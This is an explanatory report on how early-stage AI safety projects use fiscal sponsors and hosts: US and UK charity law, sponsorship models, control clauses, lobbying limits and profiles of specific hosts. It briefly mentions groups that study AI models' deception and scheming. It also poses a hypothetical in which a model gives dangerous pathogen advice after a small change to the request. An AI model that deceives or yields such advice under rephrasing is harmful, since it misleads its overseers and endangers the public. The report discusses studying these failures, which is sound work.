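# Fiscal Sponsorship and Incubation Hosts for Early-Stage AI Safety Projects

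## What is fiscal sponsorship, and why do small AI safety projects use it?

In fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity takes in a project that has no charitable status. The charity, or fiscal sponsor, receives grants and donations for the project, pays its bills and is legally responsible for how the money is spent, while the project's founders continue to lead the work. According to the House Ways and Means Committee's briefing *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026*, the project can then raise tax-deductible donations without forming a corporation, seeking its own tax exemption or filing an annual return. The term "fiscal sponsorship" does not appear in the US tax code, so sponsors rely on IRS rulings and custom. The bill would add a definition to the code, but it was still pending in August 2026, according to Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls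 of Congress* (2026).

Many small projects in AI safety, the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, begin inside a host. A *host* is any organisation in or through which a project operates before it has charitable status. The term is broader than *fiscal sponsor*, so a university can be a host without describing itself as a fiscal sponsor.

Fiscal sponsorship is much older than AI safety. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) dates it to at least 1959, when a health research institute in Boston began to offer it, and the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts* includes a sponsor that started in 1957. The 100 US sponsors that answered the 2023 survey had 12,184 projects, 4,952 of them at a single sponsor. The 59 that gave revenue figures reported a total of $2.6 billion for their projects. The most common fields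 were community development, the arts and the environment. Nobody has a full count of US sponsors, because Form 990, the annual public return of most exempt organisations, had no question about whether charities sponsor projects. The field scan's best guess is that between 500 and 5,000 are active.

Suppose four researchers want to spend a year testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, work that the field calls evaluation. A donor has offered them $500,000 for the year. They have a plan, but they have no charity, company or other legal entity, and no bank account in the team's name.

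### Why a funder may insist on a public charity

Americans loosely use "charity" to mean an organisation that meets section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code. Such an organisation generally pays no federal income tax, and its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721, the “Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026”* (2026) lists the conditions. The organisation must work primarily for purposes such as charity, education or science, and it must benefit the public. Its earnings may not enrich insiders, and its main activity may not be an unrelated business. It may not do a substantial amount of lobbying of legislators or take any part in election campaigns. These limits also apply to the projects it hosts. Ashgro, a charity that hosts AI safety projects, rules out campaigning for a candidate who favours AI safety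 laws but accepts non-partisan policy research, according to its *FAQs*.

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, explains that a public charity usually has many supporters, while a private foundation gets most of its money from a few large donors. According to the IRS's *EO operational requirements*, the law presumes that a new organisation is a private foundation unless it asks for public charity status and qualifies. A charity whose only income was $500,000 from one donor would therefore have to persuade the IRS that it could expect wider support.

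The distinction matters because a private foundation generally owes an excise tax on a grant to an organisation that is not a public charity, unless it exercises "expenditure responsibility". The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, a note for the agency's own examiners, sets out the requirements. The foundation must look into the recipient's history and managers before it pays, and obtain the recipient's signed promise to repay any misspent money, keep records and stay out of lobbying. It must then collect yearly reports on the spending and report the grant to the IRS. Failure to meet any of these requirements makes the grant taxable. In one ruling, the IRS held that a foundation had not exercised expenditure responsibility because it left a grant off its annual return, even though it later corrected the omission.

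Opinions differ on how much this deters foundations. Foley & Lardner's *Can a Private Foundation Make Grants to Organizations Other Than Public Charities?* calls the process "somewhat cumbersome" but adds that many foundations use it regularly. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *501(c)(3) Organization* says the rule makes public charities far more likely than others to get foundation grants. Both can be true, since a small foundation may refuse paperwork that one with an experienced accountant might accept.

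Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The rule for these funds is stricter. The statute, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), puts a 20% tax on any payment from such a fund to a natural person. The same tax applies to payments to most organisations that are not public charities, unless the charity holding the fund exercises expenditure responsibility. If the evaluation team's donor used such a fund to pay the $500,000 to the team's leader personally, the charity holding the fund would owe $100,000 in tax.

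Funders make these rules part of their eligibility requirements. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major AI safety funder that organises grant rounds for the investor Jaan Tallinn, expected its 2026 rounds to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all causes. A nonprofit is eligible only if it or its host has charity status, and an independent researcher must have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before applying. Outside safety research, the OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* limits a 2026 fund for community work on AI to US public charities.

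### What founding a charity involves

The evaluation team could start its own charity. It would file articles of incorporation with a state, get a taxpayer number (which is free and takes minutes), appoint a board of directors, and hold a first meeting to adopt bylaws and elect officers. Build Your Club's *User Guide*, an unofficial handbook for applicants, also recommends a conflict-of-interest policy.

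Then the team would apply to the IRS for exemption. The full application, Form 1023, costs $600 and the short one, Form 1023-EZ, costs $275, according to the IRS's *How much is the user fee for an exemption application?* and, as of July 2026, Wiss' *Form 1023 vs. 1023-EZ* (2026). This team could not use the short form, which is only for applicants that expect receipts of no more than $50,000 in each of the next three years, according to Schneider Downs' *Applying for Federal Income Tax Exemption*.

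So the team would join the slower queue. In early 2026 the IRS reported that it decided 80% of full applications within 191 days, compared with 22 days for the short form. It had not yet assigned any full applications that arrived after 8 September 2025. A 191-day wait would take up more than half of the team's grant year, and one applicant in five waits longer.

The paperwork continues after a charity is recognised. Most states require a charity to register before it asks their residents for donations. It has to run a payroll, withhold tax from salaries and file the same kind of Social Security returns as a business. It must also file an annual return, even while its application for recognition is pending. With $500,000 of receipts, the team would be too large for the simplified version, Form 990-EZ, which the Joint Committee on Taxation describes as open to organisations with receipts under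 $200,000 and assets under $500,000. Ashgro, which sells the alternative, calls this work complex, expensive and time-consuming. The official fees are very small compared with a grant of this size, but they don't include the researchers' time or whatever the team pays a lawyer and an accountant.

### One grant, from funder to salary

Suppose instead that the team finds a host, and that the donor's money is in a donor-advised fund. The host's managers must first decide that testing AI models serves the host's own charitable purpose, and then the team signs an agreement with the host. The donor recommends the grant, and the charity that holds the fund pays the $500,000 to the host rather than to the four researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) tells applicants that charities typically receive money within about 20 business days of approval, but that checks by a donor-advised fund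 can add one to three months.

The host records the grant as restricted funds, which it may spend only on the purpose the donor named, and keeps a percentage as its fee. Under Model A, which was the most common arrangement by a small margin in the survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues, the project becomes legally part of the host and the host employs the researchers. Each month the host's payroll staff withhold tax from a researcher's salary, send her the rest and charge the full cost to the project's balance. She pays income tax because the host's tax exemption does not cover her wages. Under Model C, the project has its own legal identity and receives grants from the host.

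Convergence Analysis, an AI safety research nonprofit that also hosts a few outside teams, describes its role similarly. It says it receives and holds the money, provides contracts, makes it possible to pay salaries and expenses, files returns and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose.

That last check is legally necessary. If a host merely passes money along, the IRS may treat the gift as if the donor had paid the researchers directly, and the donor can lose the deduction. Under an IRS ruling, the host must therefore have "full control of the donated funds, and discretion as to their use". The team's leader can draw up the budget and choose the experiments, but the host makes the final decision on spending.

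### Why the arrangement suits AI safety work

The most obvious reason to use a fiscal sponsor is to save time. AI safety funders often pay for a year or less of work, and some pay quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes "speculation grants", fast awards outside its main rounds, and most recipients have the money within a month of approval. A team founding its own charity could wait six months or more for tax exemption before it could apply for such a grant as a nonprofit. With a host, it could apply immediately and start work when the money arrived.

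If one of the four evaluators lives in London and another in Toronto, a new US charity also has to work out whether it can lawfully pay each of them as a local employee or a contractor, and which country's tax rules apply. Ashgro accepts projects based in most countries, and an experienced host may have solved the same problem for an earlier team. A foreign researcher who wants to move to the United States usually needs an employer to sponsor the visa. Four people without a legal entity cannot sponsor one, but a host that employs the researcher can if it is willing.

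AI safety projects also change quickly. A new generation of models can make a set of tests obsolete, and a team may disband, join a larger laboratory or become a company within the year. Closing a hosted project can be as simple as ending the agreement and settling the remaining money with the funder, whereas closing a charity means dissolving a corporation, filing final returns and passing any remaining assets to another charity. Ashgro lists projects that are or may be temporary among those that suit it, and gives as examples an independent technical researcher with a grant and a new five-person policy group. Short-lived projects in other fields, such as one-off arts festivals, face the same problem.

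However, some funders are wary of hosted projects. *Considering Barriers to Funding Fiscal Sponsorship* (Zettas, Ely and Andersson, 2026) draws on interviews with 68 leaders of sponsors and sponsored projects. They reported that funders often regard such projects as less legitimate and resist paying the sponsor's share when it looks like a fee. A project also shares its sponsor's taxpayer number, which can make it ineligible for some grants. The interviews give only the recipients' side and concern US philanthropy in general. The prejudice is probably weaker in AI safety, where a large funder names fiscal sponsorship in its eligibility rules.

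### Doing without a host

Without a host, the four evaluators can still do their research, publish it and sign contracts in their own names. But the team cannot employ anyone or apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a nonprofit. They have several other ways to receive the money.

The simplest option is a grant to one person. Some grantmakers in the field, including the Long-Term Future Fund, pay individuals. A private foundation can too, but if the grant is for study, research or similar purposes, it must choose recipients objectively and get its procedure approved in advance, according to the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*. RSM, an accounting firm, puts the 2026 fee for that approval at $3,500. An individual grant may be enough for a lone researcher with a willing funder. It works badly for a team of four, because one member would personally hold half a million dollars,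 might have to report it as income, and would have to pay the other three as employees or contractors.

A university post solves most of the same problems as a fiscal sponsor, because the university already has tax-exempt status, a payroll and usually an office that deals with visas. The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts several applications from one university if each comes from a separate laboratory or project. However, someone on the team needs a position at the university, and its rules on hiring, contracts and overheads then apply to the project.

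The team could also form a company, often within days. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can recommend grants to, or investments in, companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia that already exist and have a bank account. Background checks take one to three months. A company can sell its evaluations to AI developers, which may suit this team well. But it pays tax on its profits, and its supporters get no deduction. A foundation can give it a grant only for charitable purposes and must exercise expenditure responsibility.

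Starting out as an independent charity is more practical than the waiting time suggests. A foundation can pay a new organisation before the IRS has decided on its application, and Foley & Lardner recommend expenditure responsibility as protection in case the application fails. The team can also ask the IRS to process a full application faster. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, a pending grant can justify this if losing it would damage the organisation's ability to operate. The team has to make the request in writing and explain the reason in full. It helps to name the funder, the amount and the date the grant will be lost, but the IRS can still refuse.

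## Who holds the money, employs the staff and makes the decisions?

Who holds a project's money and employs its staff depends mainly on whether the project is legally separate from its host. US lawyers and hosts refer to the arrangements by letters from lawyer Gregory Colvin's book *Fiscal Sponsorship: 6 Ways to Do It Right* (third edition, 2019, with Stephanie Petit). The book's summary, *The Models*, ranks six arrangements by the project's financial independence, which is lowest in Model A. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) calls Models A and C the two most common. A newer variant, Model L, puts the project in a limited liability company (LLC) that the host owns outright.

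### Three legal forms

A Model A project is part of the host, so the law treats it like any programme that the host's own managers devised. If the four evaluators join a host under Model A, the host owns the $500,000, rents their office and signs the cloud computing contract. *The Use of LLCs in Fiscal Sponsorship* (Chiodini and Colvin, 2011) recommends Model A for projects with an uncertain future and for organisers who never intend to set up a corporation.

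Under Model C, the evaluators would need their own legal entity, such as a new nonprofit corporation, unless one of them took the grant personally. Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* describes how the host vets the team, approves it as a recipient and signs a grant agreement with it. Funders pay the host, which makes grants to the team, and the team reports how it spent them. The grants normally have to be for a particular project, because section 501(c)(3) does not otherwise bind the recipient.

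Fundraising under Model C is awkward because the host becomes a mere conduit if the team's corporation asks for donations to itself. The blog suggests that individual team members instead raise money as authorised volunteers of the host, for the project's purposes rather than for the corporation. Chiodini and Colvin think Model C may suit a team that has already incorporated and is waiting for the IRS to recognise its exemption. Models A and C differ so much that Erin Bradrick, a law partner of the blog's author, wants the term "fiscal sponsorship" used only for Model A.

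Chiodini and Colvin proposed Model L for a host that would accept a Model A project if not for the risk of being sued. Their example is a community foundation that some teachers have asked to run summer camps for children. The foundation sets up an LLC that it alone owns and appoints managers to run it. State law treats the LLC as a separate entity with its own debts. For federal income tax, the IRS generally ignores the LLC and, according to the Joint Committee on Taxation, treats it as a branch of the charity, so it doesn't need its own exemption. In 2011 it was unclear whether donors could deduct gifts made directly to such an LLC. IRS rules have since changed, and *The Models* now lists the ability to receive deductible gifts in its own name among the LLC's advantages.

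That separation takes work to maintain. The managers should hold meetings and keep minutes, keep the company's own books and use a separate bank account. The company has to handle its own payroll taxes, and some states charge it fees. When Chiodini and Colvin wrote, California charged $800 a year plus up to about $12,000 depending on income. A four-person team on a one-year grant would probably find this too much trouble unless its work carried unusual legal risk.

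The table below is based mainly on Chiodini and Colvin's comparison of the models.

| | Model A | Model C | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the project is in law | Part of the host | A separate person or organisation | A company that the host owns |
| Who owns the donated money | The host | The host, until it pays a grant to the project | The host or the company, depending on which received it |
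| Who employs the staff | The host | The project | The company |
| Who signs contracts | The host | The project | The company |
| Who owns code, data and papers | The host, unless the agreement provides otherwise | Usually the project | The company, and so indirectly the host |
| Who files returns | The host files Form 990 and payroll returns | The host files Form 990; the project files whatever its legal status requires | The host includes the company in its Form 990; the company files payroll returns and sometimes state and local ones |
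| How the host can stop the work | Close the project | Refuse further grants | Replace the managers or dissolve the company |

### Why the host must be able to refuse a payment

Under all three models, the host needs the power to refuse or stop a payment, even if it never expects to use it. The requirement that the host keep discretion and control over the funds comes largely from IRS rulings in the 1960s.

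The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966) concerned an American charity whose founders wanted to pay for scientific and other projects at a foreign charity. Gifts to a foreign charity are not deductible, and the American charity's name suggested that it existed to help the foreign one. The IRS therefore had to decide which of the two charities donors were really giving to.

The IRS allowed the deduction because the charity's bylaws gave its board control over the money. Only the board could make grants. It reviewed each request, required regular accounts of the spending and could refuse any grant "in its absolute discretion". The charity could raise money for a foreign project only after the board had approved it, and the board could later withdraw its approval and use the money for other charitable purposes. The charity also refused gifts made on the condition that the money go to the foreign organisation.

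*Conduit Organizations*, a training text for IRS staff by Huetter and Brockner, collects the court cases that distinguish a gift to a charity from a gift to a particular person. In a 1943 case, a taxpayer who paid for the education of a particular child in a charity's care got no deduction, even though the payments may have saved the charity money. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused a deduction to parents who had put money directly into the bank accounts of their two sons, who were unpaid missionaries. But in 1964 the Tax Court allowed a deduction to a taxpayer whose gifts named four missionaries, because the mission pooled all its gifts and distributed them according to need. A donor can evidently express a preference for a person as long as the charity remains free to ignore it.

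The evaluators' donor can therefore restrict the $500,000 to testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, and can give expecting these four people to do the work. To be deductible, the gift cannot come with a promise that the host will pay the team's leader whatever happens. Similarly, according to Chiodini and Colvin, if a private foundation earmarks its grant for a Model C recipient that is not a public charity, it must exercise expenditure responsibility as if it had paid the recipient directly.

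Under the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968), a host charity can fund organisations that are not tax-exempt without losing its own exemption if it pays only for specific projects that serve its own purposes, retains control and discretion over the money, and keeps records to prove how the recipients spent it. This ruling matters most for Model C, where the recipient has no exemption. A bill pending in Congress would also make a charity pay a 20% tax on money it moved through an "improper conduit arrangement".

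### What founders hold and what the board keeps

Hosts know that founders want independence, and they advertise it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has hosted AI safety groups such as Apollo Research, told applicants for 2024 that founders "maintain autonomy and decision-making authority" while it provides "fiduciary oversight". Hack Club, a nonprofit, refers in the *Contract FAQ* for its hosted projects to "the full control you have over your organization". By contrast, the *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026) from Superbloom, another host, says that under Model A "the sponsor has complete control over the project".

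Superbloom's version is closer to the law, and the other two describe how hosts usually behave. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, a host may delegate management of the money to a project's leaders but must keep ultimate authority over it. Founders may run a project for years without the board overruling them, but they do so with authority the board has delegated. Rethink Priorities also expects its projects to follow its employment practices, including its policies on harassment and conflicts of interest.

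A contract can give founders firmer rights. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship and Donor Intent*, the party that signs a Model A agreement with the host may have the right to enforce it, end it and move the project elsewhere with its assets and liabilities. But while the project stays with the host, the people who run it should act only as the host's authorised agents.

Someone outside the host has to hold these rights. A Model A project is part of the host and cannot enforce a contract against it, so Chiodini and Colvin recommend that the project's director or an advisory committee sign the agreement. Founders have less power under Model L, where the agreement would normally be between the host and a company whose managers the host can dismiss. Chiodini and Colvin suggest naming the founders in the agreement as third parties with the right to end the sponsorship and move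 the project. Founders can also ask funders for a "key-man" provision, a grant term that depends on a particular person staying with the project.

No contract can remove the board's final say over spending or its duty to keep the work within the host's charitable purposes. Chiodini and Colvin think a host may even close a Model A project and spend the balance on another of its programmes, if it believes this would better serve the purpose donors gave for. The terms of the grants, state law on charitable trusts and the sponsorship agreement all limit this power. A host could perhaps move the evaluators' money to a different team that tests AI models, but could not spend it on malaria nets. Founders often find even this limited power hard to accept, especially when they were the ones who knew the funder.

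### The clauses that settle control

Social Impact Commons' *‘Model A’ Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement Template* (2023), written with its member hosts, shows where the boundary usually lies. The agreement is between the host and a steering committee, an unincorporated association with little legal function except to hold the project's rights under the contract. The four evaluators could form the committee, perhaps with an outside adviser. Their leader would be project director, employed by the host to run the work day to day. The director signs a statement that she has read the agreement, but she is not a party to it. The *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* used by Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that hosts free-software projects, is a useful comparison.

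The purpose clause comes first because the other clauses depend on it. In it, the host records that the project serves the host's charitable purposes, and an annex describes the work. The two sides review the annex every year, and the host must approve any material change before the team acts on it. For example, the evaluators would need permission to move from testing models to campaigning for a law. They should therefore write the annex broadly enough to cover the research they may want to do in a year's time.

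The host and the project share control of the budget. They draw it up together each year, and the host needs the project's approval for it. The host signs all contracts, but only with the director's consent, and the director or someone she chooses must approve every expense. The team cannot commit money that it does not have. The host keeps the grants in a restricted fund, but the interest normally goes to the host's general operations. Software Freedom Conservancy keeps more discretion. It may spend a project's fund on its own, as long as it follows the project's purposes as nearly as possible "within Conservancy's sole judgment", and it does not treat donors' wishes as legally binding.

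The template requires the host to approve every hiring, dismissal and disciplinary decision, and hiring also needs the director's agreement. Convergence Analysis leaves its projects to recruit and manage their own people. Staff are "at-will" employees, whom a US employer can generally dismiss without giving a reason. The host must ask for the steering committee's advice before replacing the director, but it does not need the committee's consent.

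During the agreement, the host also holds the project's copyrights, name, logo and other property, and registers the website and social media accounts to itself. Superbloom likewise owns whatever a Model A project creates unless a written agreement says otherwise. Hack Club tells its projects that it holds their intellectual property as a legal formality and that the property will go with them if they leave. Before signing, a team should list the code and data it already owns. New Media Rights' guide for projects seeking a sponsor includes this among its first questions and also covers how to take a website address along when leaving.

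For much AI safety research, ownership matters less than these clauses suggest. If the evaluators publish their code under an open licence, they can keep using it whoever owns the copyright. Software Freedom Conservancy requires such licences for all its projects' software. Ownership matters more for test questions, because an evaluation loses much of its value if AI developers can train their models on the answers. The evaluators would have to keep some questions private, and whoever owned them would decide who could use them next.

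The template leaves most public statements to the project. The steering committee and the director must make sure that publications describe the host's role accurately, contain no falsehood that could reasonably lead to a defamation suit, and respect copyright and privacy law. They need the host's approval only for a publication that may raise one of these concerns. The host must consult the director before answering journalists' questions about the project, and the project must consult the host before answering questions about the host.

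Under a broader clause, the director and the committee make the strategic and programme decisions, and the host agrees to support them. The host may intervene if a decision threatens its tax exemption, breaks a written policy or exposes it to "undue regulatory, legal, reputational risk". Only the host's board or executive director can intervene, and they must first discuss the matter with the project and make a good-faith effort to adopt the project's recommendations. Software Freedom Conservancy promises to intervene in a project's activities only if the software is not free or the project breaks the rules on charitable use of funds, and does not list reputational risk as a reason. But the same contract leaves the project "subject at all times to the direction and control" of Conservancy's board.

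If talks fail, the template requires mediation before either side goes to court. Either side can end the agreement with 60 days' notice. The project's assets and liabilities then normally go to another public charity that the committee proposes and the host judges able to take them on.

### One lobbying limit for every project

AI policy groups have another reason to read their host's agreement closely. A Model A project's lobbying counts as the host's own, according to Alliance for Justice's *Fiscal Sponsors and Advocacy* (2025), so all the host's projects share one legal limit. Research and public education generally do not count towards the limit, but work on a ballot measure does. The evaluators could publish a report on the dangers of a new model without using any of the limit, but asking legislators to vote for a bill that requires testing for those dangers would use some of it.

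A public charity can choose to have the IRS measure its lobbying by how much it spends. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists the limits. A charity that spends up to $500,000 a year on its exempt purposes may use 20% of it for lobbying. The percentage falls in steps for larger charities, and no charity may spend more than $1 million on lobbying, a limit reached at a budget of $17 million. A charity that exceeds its limit in a given year pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its exemption if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period. Charities that do not make this choice are subject to the vaguer rule against substantial lobbying.

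Projects that share a limit can spend much less on lobbying than they could as independent charities. Twenty independent charities that each spent $500,000 a year could put $100,000 each into lobbying, or $2 million together. If the same twenty were Model A projects of one host with a total budget of $10 million, their joint limit would be $650,000. A Model L project should have no separate limit either, because federal tax law treats its activities as the host's own.

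A single policy group can benefit from sharing its host's lobbying limit. Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Little used tax form clears way for nonprofits advocacy* explains that a project may lobby beyond what its own budget would permit if the host as a whole stays within the limit. For example, a $500,000 policy group whose host also has nineteen research teams that never lobby could spend $300,000 on lobbying, if its funders and the host agreed. If the other projects were policy groups too, much less of the limit would be available to it.

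Hosts therefore track lobbying and often approve it in advance. Under the Social Impact Commons template, a project submits all its lobbying plans and spending to the host beforehand. Tides, a large US host, encourages its projects to lobby within the law but tracks all their lobbying because of the cap. Software Freedom Conservancy accepts no money that a donor has earmarked for influencing legislation. An AI policy team should ask a prospective host how much of the cap its other projects already use, and who decides when two projects want the same share.

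### When the host and the founders disagree about a paper

Suppose the evaluators find that a popular AI model gives dangerous advice about pathogens after a small change to the user's request. They want to publish the finding with the exact wording of their tests. The model's developer gave them early access under a confidentiality agreement, which the host signed because it signs all the project's contracts. The host's executive director objects that the paper could help someone cause harm, that the developer might sue, and that some of the host's donors work for the developer.

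Under the template, the project's director and committee make the initial decision to publish, and the host has to justify stopping them. The host's best argument is the confidentiality agreement. If the agreement covers test results, publishing them would breach a contract to which the host is a party, which is plainly a legal risk. The template does not list misuse as a ground for intervention, but the host can overrule a project that breaks its written policies, and it can adopt a policy on hazardous research after giving the project notice and a chance to comment. The concern about donors is the weakest of the three arguments, because the template permits intervention over a reputational risk only if the risk is "undue", and it does not define the word.

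The host must then discuss the matter with the director, and with the committee if she asks. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the developer first, wait an agreed number of weeks and publish the result without the exact wording. If the host still refuses, the founders have few quick remedies. They can ask for mediation. They could post the paper without permission, but the host holds the copyright and employs all four of them. They can also give 60 days' notice and look for a charity willing to publish. The paper and the data would move with the project, but so would its liabilities, which might well include the promise of confidentiality.

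Under Model C the founders would be in a much stronger position, because their own corporation would have signed the confidentiality agreement and would usually own the paper. The host could refuse the next grant but would have no power over the corporation. But the team would have to run its own payroll and defend itself if the developer sued.

A team that expects to publish unwelcome results should settle these points before it joins a Model A host. The agreement could list the grounds on which the host may delay a paper, set a deadline for its objections, and give the team a permanent licence to use the code and data it produces. A careful host may welcome these terms because it would then know in advance which publications it has to read, but it will still need a way to stop a paper that endangers its tax exemption.

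### Hosting under UK charity law

In England and Wales, a charity's trustees, the equivalent of a US board, have a similar responsibility. British guidance bases it on their duty to use the charity's money only for its own purposes, whereas the American rulings focus on the donor's deduction and the host's exemption. The Charity Commission's *The essential trustee* calls spending on the wrong purposes "a very serious matter", and trustees may have to repay the charity personally.

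A charity can run a project itself or fund a separate body that is not a charity. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, advises trustees to take particular care when funding a non-charity. They have to assess, manage and regularly review the risks of a close connection with it, and record what they have done. *Final draft guidance for connected charities*, from the regulator, the Charity Commission, accepts that the two organisations may share staff, directors or a name, and may regularly work on joint projects that further the charity's purposes. Trustees should also check how a recipient uses the money. The Commission's *Due diligence, monitoring and end use of funds* calls for monitoring in proportion to the risk, so a small grant to a known researcher needs less monitoring than a large one to a new company abroad.

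In practice, a British host can give an AI safety team much the same working freedom as an American one. Some hosts operate in both countries. Rethink Priorities, for example, has offered to employ project staff through its US or UK entity. The team's commercial work would need the most care. If the evaluator who lives in London formed a company that published safety research and sold private advice to AI developers, a charity could pay for the research but could not subsidise the advice.

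## Which organisations host AI safety projects, and how do they differ?

In 2026, at least eight organisations offered to host AI safety projects or hold money for them. Some take only a few teams, while the largest, which sponsors charitable work of every kind, has more than 600 projects. They also differ in how closely they look at the research. Some choose projects they want to see succeed, while others mainly ask whether the work is charitable and who will fund it.

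### The Rethink Priorities Special Projects Program

Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded Rethink Priorities in 2018 to research how donors can do the most good. In four years it grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50, and in 2022 it set up the Special Projects Program to offer other teams its experience of running an organisation. According to the launch announcement, Rethink Priorities staff would start some projects, which would later close or become independent, and outside founders would lead the rest and pay a fee for fiscal sponsorship. The early in-house projects included a retreat on AI strategy and Condor Camp, which trained university students in Brazil. Epoch, which studies trends in AI, was an early sponsored project.

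The programme can take on nearly all of a project's administration. Its staff receive grants, keep the accounts, pay invoices, run the payroll and arrange benefits. They will also organise events, run hiring rounds, train managers and help with US and UK visas. Rethink Priorities can employ people itself in the US and UK. Elsewhere, it uses an employer of record, a company that legally employs someone on behalf of an organisation with no entity in that country. Of the four evaluators, the one in London would have a British contract and the one in Toronto would be hired through an employer of record. The team would still have to find its own money. Staff will review and coordinate grant applications, but they won't write them or speak to funders for the project.

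A team applies by filling in a form that takes five to ten minutes. According to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, the work has to fit the organisation's mission, and the team must have funding or expect to get it. Applications for that round closed on 6 January, and applicants were to hear about the next stage four days later. The programme also picks projects on merit, since its stated purpose from the start was to advance work that Rethink Priorities wanted to see happen. In 2022 it was most interested in very large projects meant to benefit the distant future, such as refuges where people could survive a catastrophe. For 2026, Davis planned to take on mainly projects that reduce risks from AI.

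The table compares the running totals in the organisation's tax return for 2023 (reproduced in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*) with those for the end of 2025 in Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*.

| Since July 2022 | Tax return for 2023 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest in sponsorship | 71 | 195 |
| Projects supported | 12 | 15 |
| Hiring rounds completed for projects | 7 | 16 |
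| Project staff onboarded | 71 | 114 |
| Of those, recruited by the programme itself | 42 | 42 |
| In-person events | 8 | 20 |
| People attending events | 219 | 500 |

By the end of 2025 the projects had also spent $19.7 million in direct costs, and the programme's team of five had obtained 32 visas for project staff. The projects' annual spending rose by about half, from $5.1 million in 2023 to a forecast $7.7 million in 2025. The table's figure for people the programme recruited itself looks out of date, because it is 42 in both columns even though the programme completed nine more hiring rounds in between.

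An acceptance rate would compare completed applications with offers, and the published totals include neither. Dividing the 15 projects by the 195 expressions of interest gives 8%, but the two totals measure different things. An expression of interest is much less than an application, since people can send one before they have a funder, and a team that sends an updated form may be counted twice. Some of the 195 presumably found another host or never raised any money. The 15 include projects that Rethink Priorities' own staff started, which had no need to apply for sponsorship. The launch announcement, the tax return and the later reports together list at least 16 projects, so the total of 15 must leave something out, perhaps a one-off event such as the strategy retreat.

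Even so, places are scarce. Between the two reports, expressions of interest rose by 124, while the number of supported projects rose by three. In 2025 the programme received 40 expressions of interest and had eight sponsored projects and one services-only contract. Davis describes seven of the sponsored projects, five of which were already in the programme the year before.

Those seven are fairly representative of the projects the programme accepts. Four work entirely on AI. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and scheming, Truthful AI studies deception and related failures in language models, the Vista Institute for AI Policy teaches lawyers and students about AI policy, and the Centre for AI Security and Access works on how to share AI widely without losing safeguards. The Global Challenges Project runs student workshops on AI and biological risks. Of the other two, one builds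 forecasting tools and the other helps management consultants change careers. The average hosted project was expected to spend between $850,000 and $960,000 in 2025, though a few large ones probably account for much of the total. The evaluators, with $500,000, would be smaller than average but not out of place.

Rethink Priorities was still accepting expressions of interest in the programme from new projects in May 2026, and Davis had promised another call for proposals that year.

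### Other hosts that take in whole teams

Ashgro, which also dates from 2022, works only with AI safety projects. It had about ten employees, all remote, according to Built In's *Ashgro Inc*. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* names two of its projects: AI Safety Info, a reference website, and Timaeus, a research organisation. For more examples, Ashgro refers readers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommended grants for 2025, where its name appears beside the projects it sponsors. The list suggests that a major funder accepts Ashgro as a host, but doesn't give the total number of projects it sponsors.

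Ashgro, which uses Model A, handles accounts, grants, expenses and personnel matters, and project leaders can check their remaining balance online. Its service is narrower than that of Rethink Priorities, which will also run a recruitment campaign or a conference. Ashgro's published criteria cover a project's subject, funding, size and likely duration, but not the quality of its research, so a weak project with a generous donor might well qualify, provided its purpose is charitable.

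Alongside its own research, Convergence Analysis has hosted Modeling Cooperation, Technologies for Pandemic Defense and a research partnership with a team in Oxford. It is the only host here that publishes a minimum size, requiring projects to spend at least $100,000 a year. They must also start within six months and have strong funding prospects. After one introductory call, Convergence Analysis considers whether it has room, whether the work is charitable and fits its mission, and where the money comes from, then decides within two weeks. It warns that it often refuses projects only because it is full. The evaluators could apply, but a lone researcher with a $40,000 grant would fall below the minimum.

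SparkWell, a programme of the charity Anti Entropy, hosts projects that intend to become independent organisations. Each joins for 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it can raise money through Anti Entropy's tax exemption, hire staff and test its idea. A staff member meets the founders monthly and follows their progress towards independence. At its launch SparkWell had six projects. AI Safety Brazil, which aims to improve the Brazilian government's and civil society's understanding of AI safety, was on the 24-month track. Others worked on fish welfare and lung disease. SparkWell assesses a project's likely impact and its team's abilities, so it judges merit more directly than Ashgro or Convergence Analysis does.

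A fixed term suits founders who already know they want a charity. It would suit the evaluators less if they expected to disband after a year, because they'd be preparing for independence they might never need.

AISafety.com's *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organisations, describes the Players Philanthropy Fund as a general sponsor with more than 600 charitable projects worldwide and a simplified joining process. A sponsor of that size must have dealt with most kinds of grant and expense, but it is less likely to know AI safety funders or to have staff who can tell whether an evaluation would be dangerous to publish. The toolkit also lists Beacon, a more specialised sponsor that offers administrative support to researchers working to prevent catastrophes.

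### University groups and small grants

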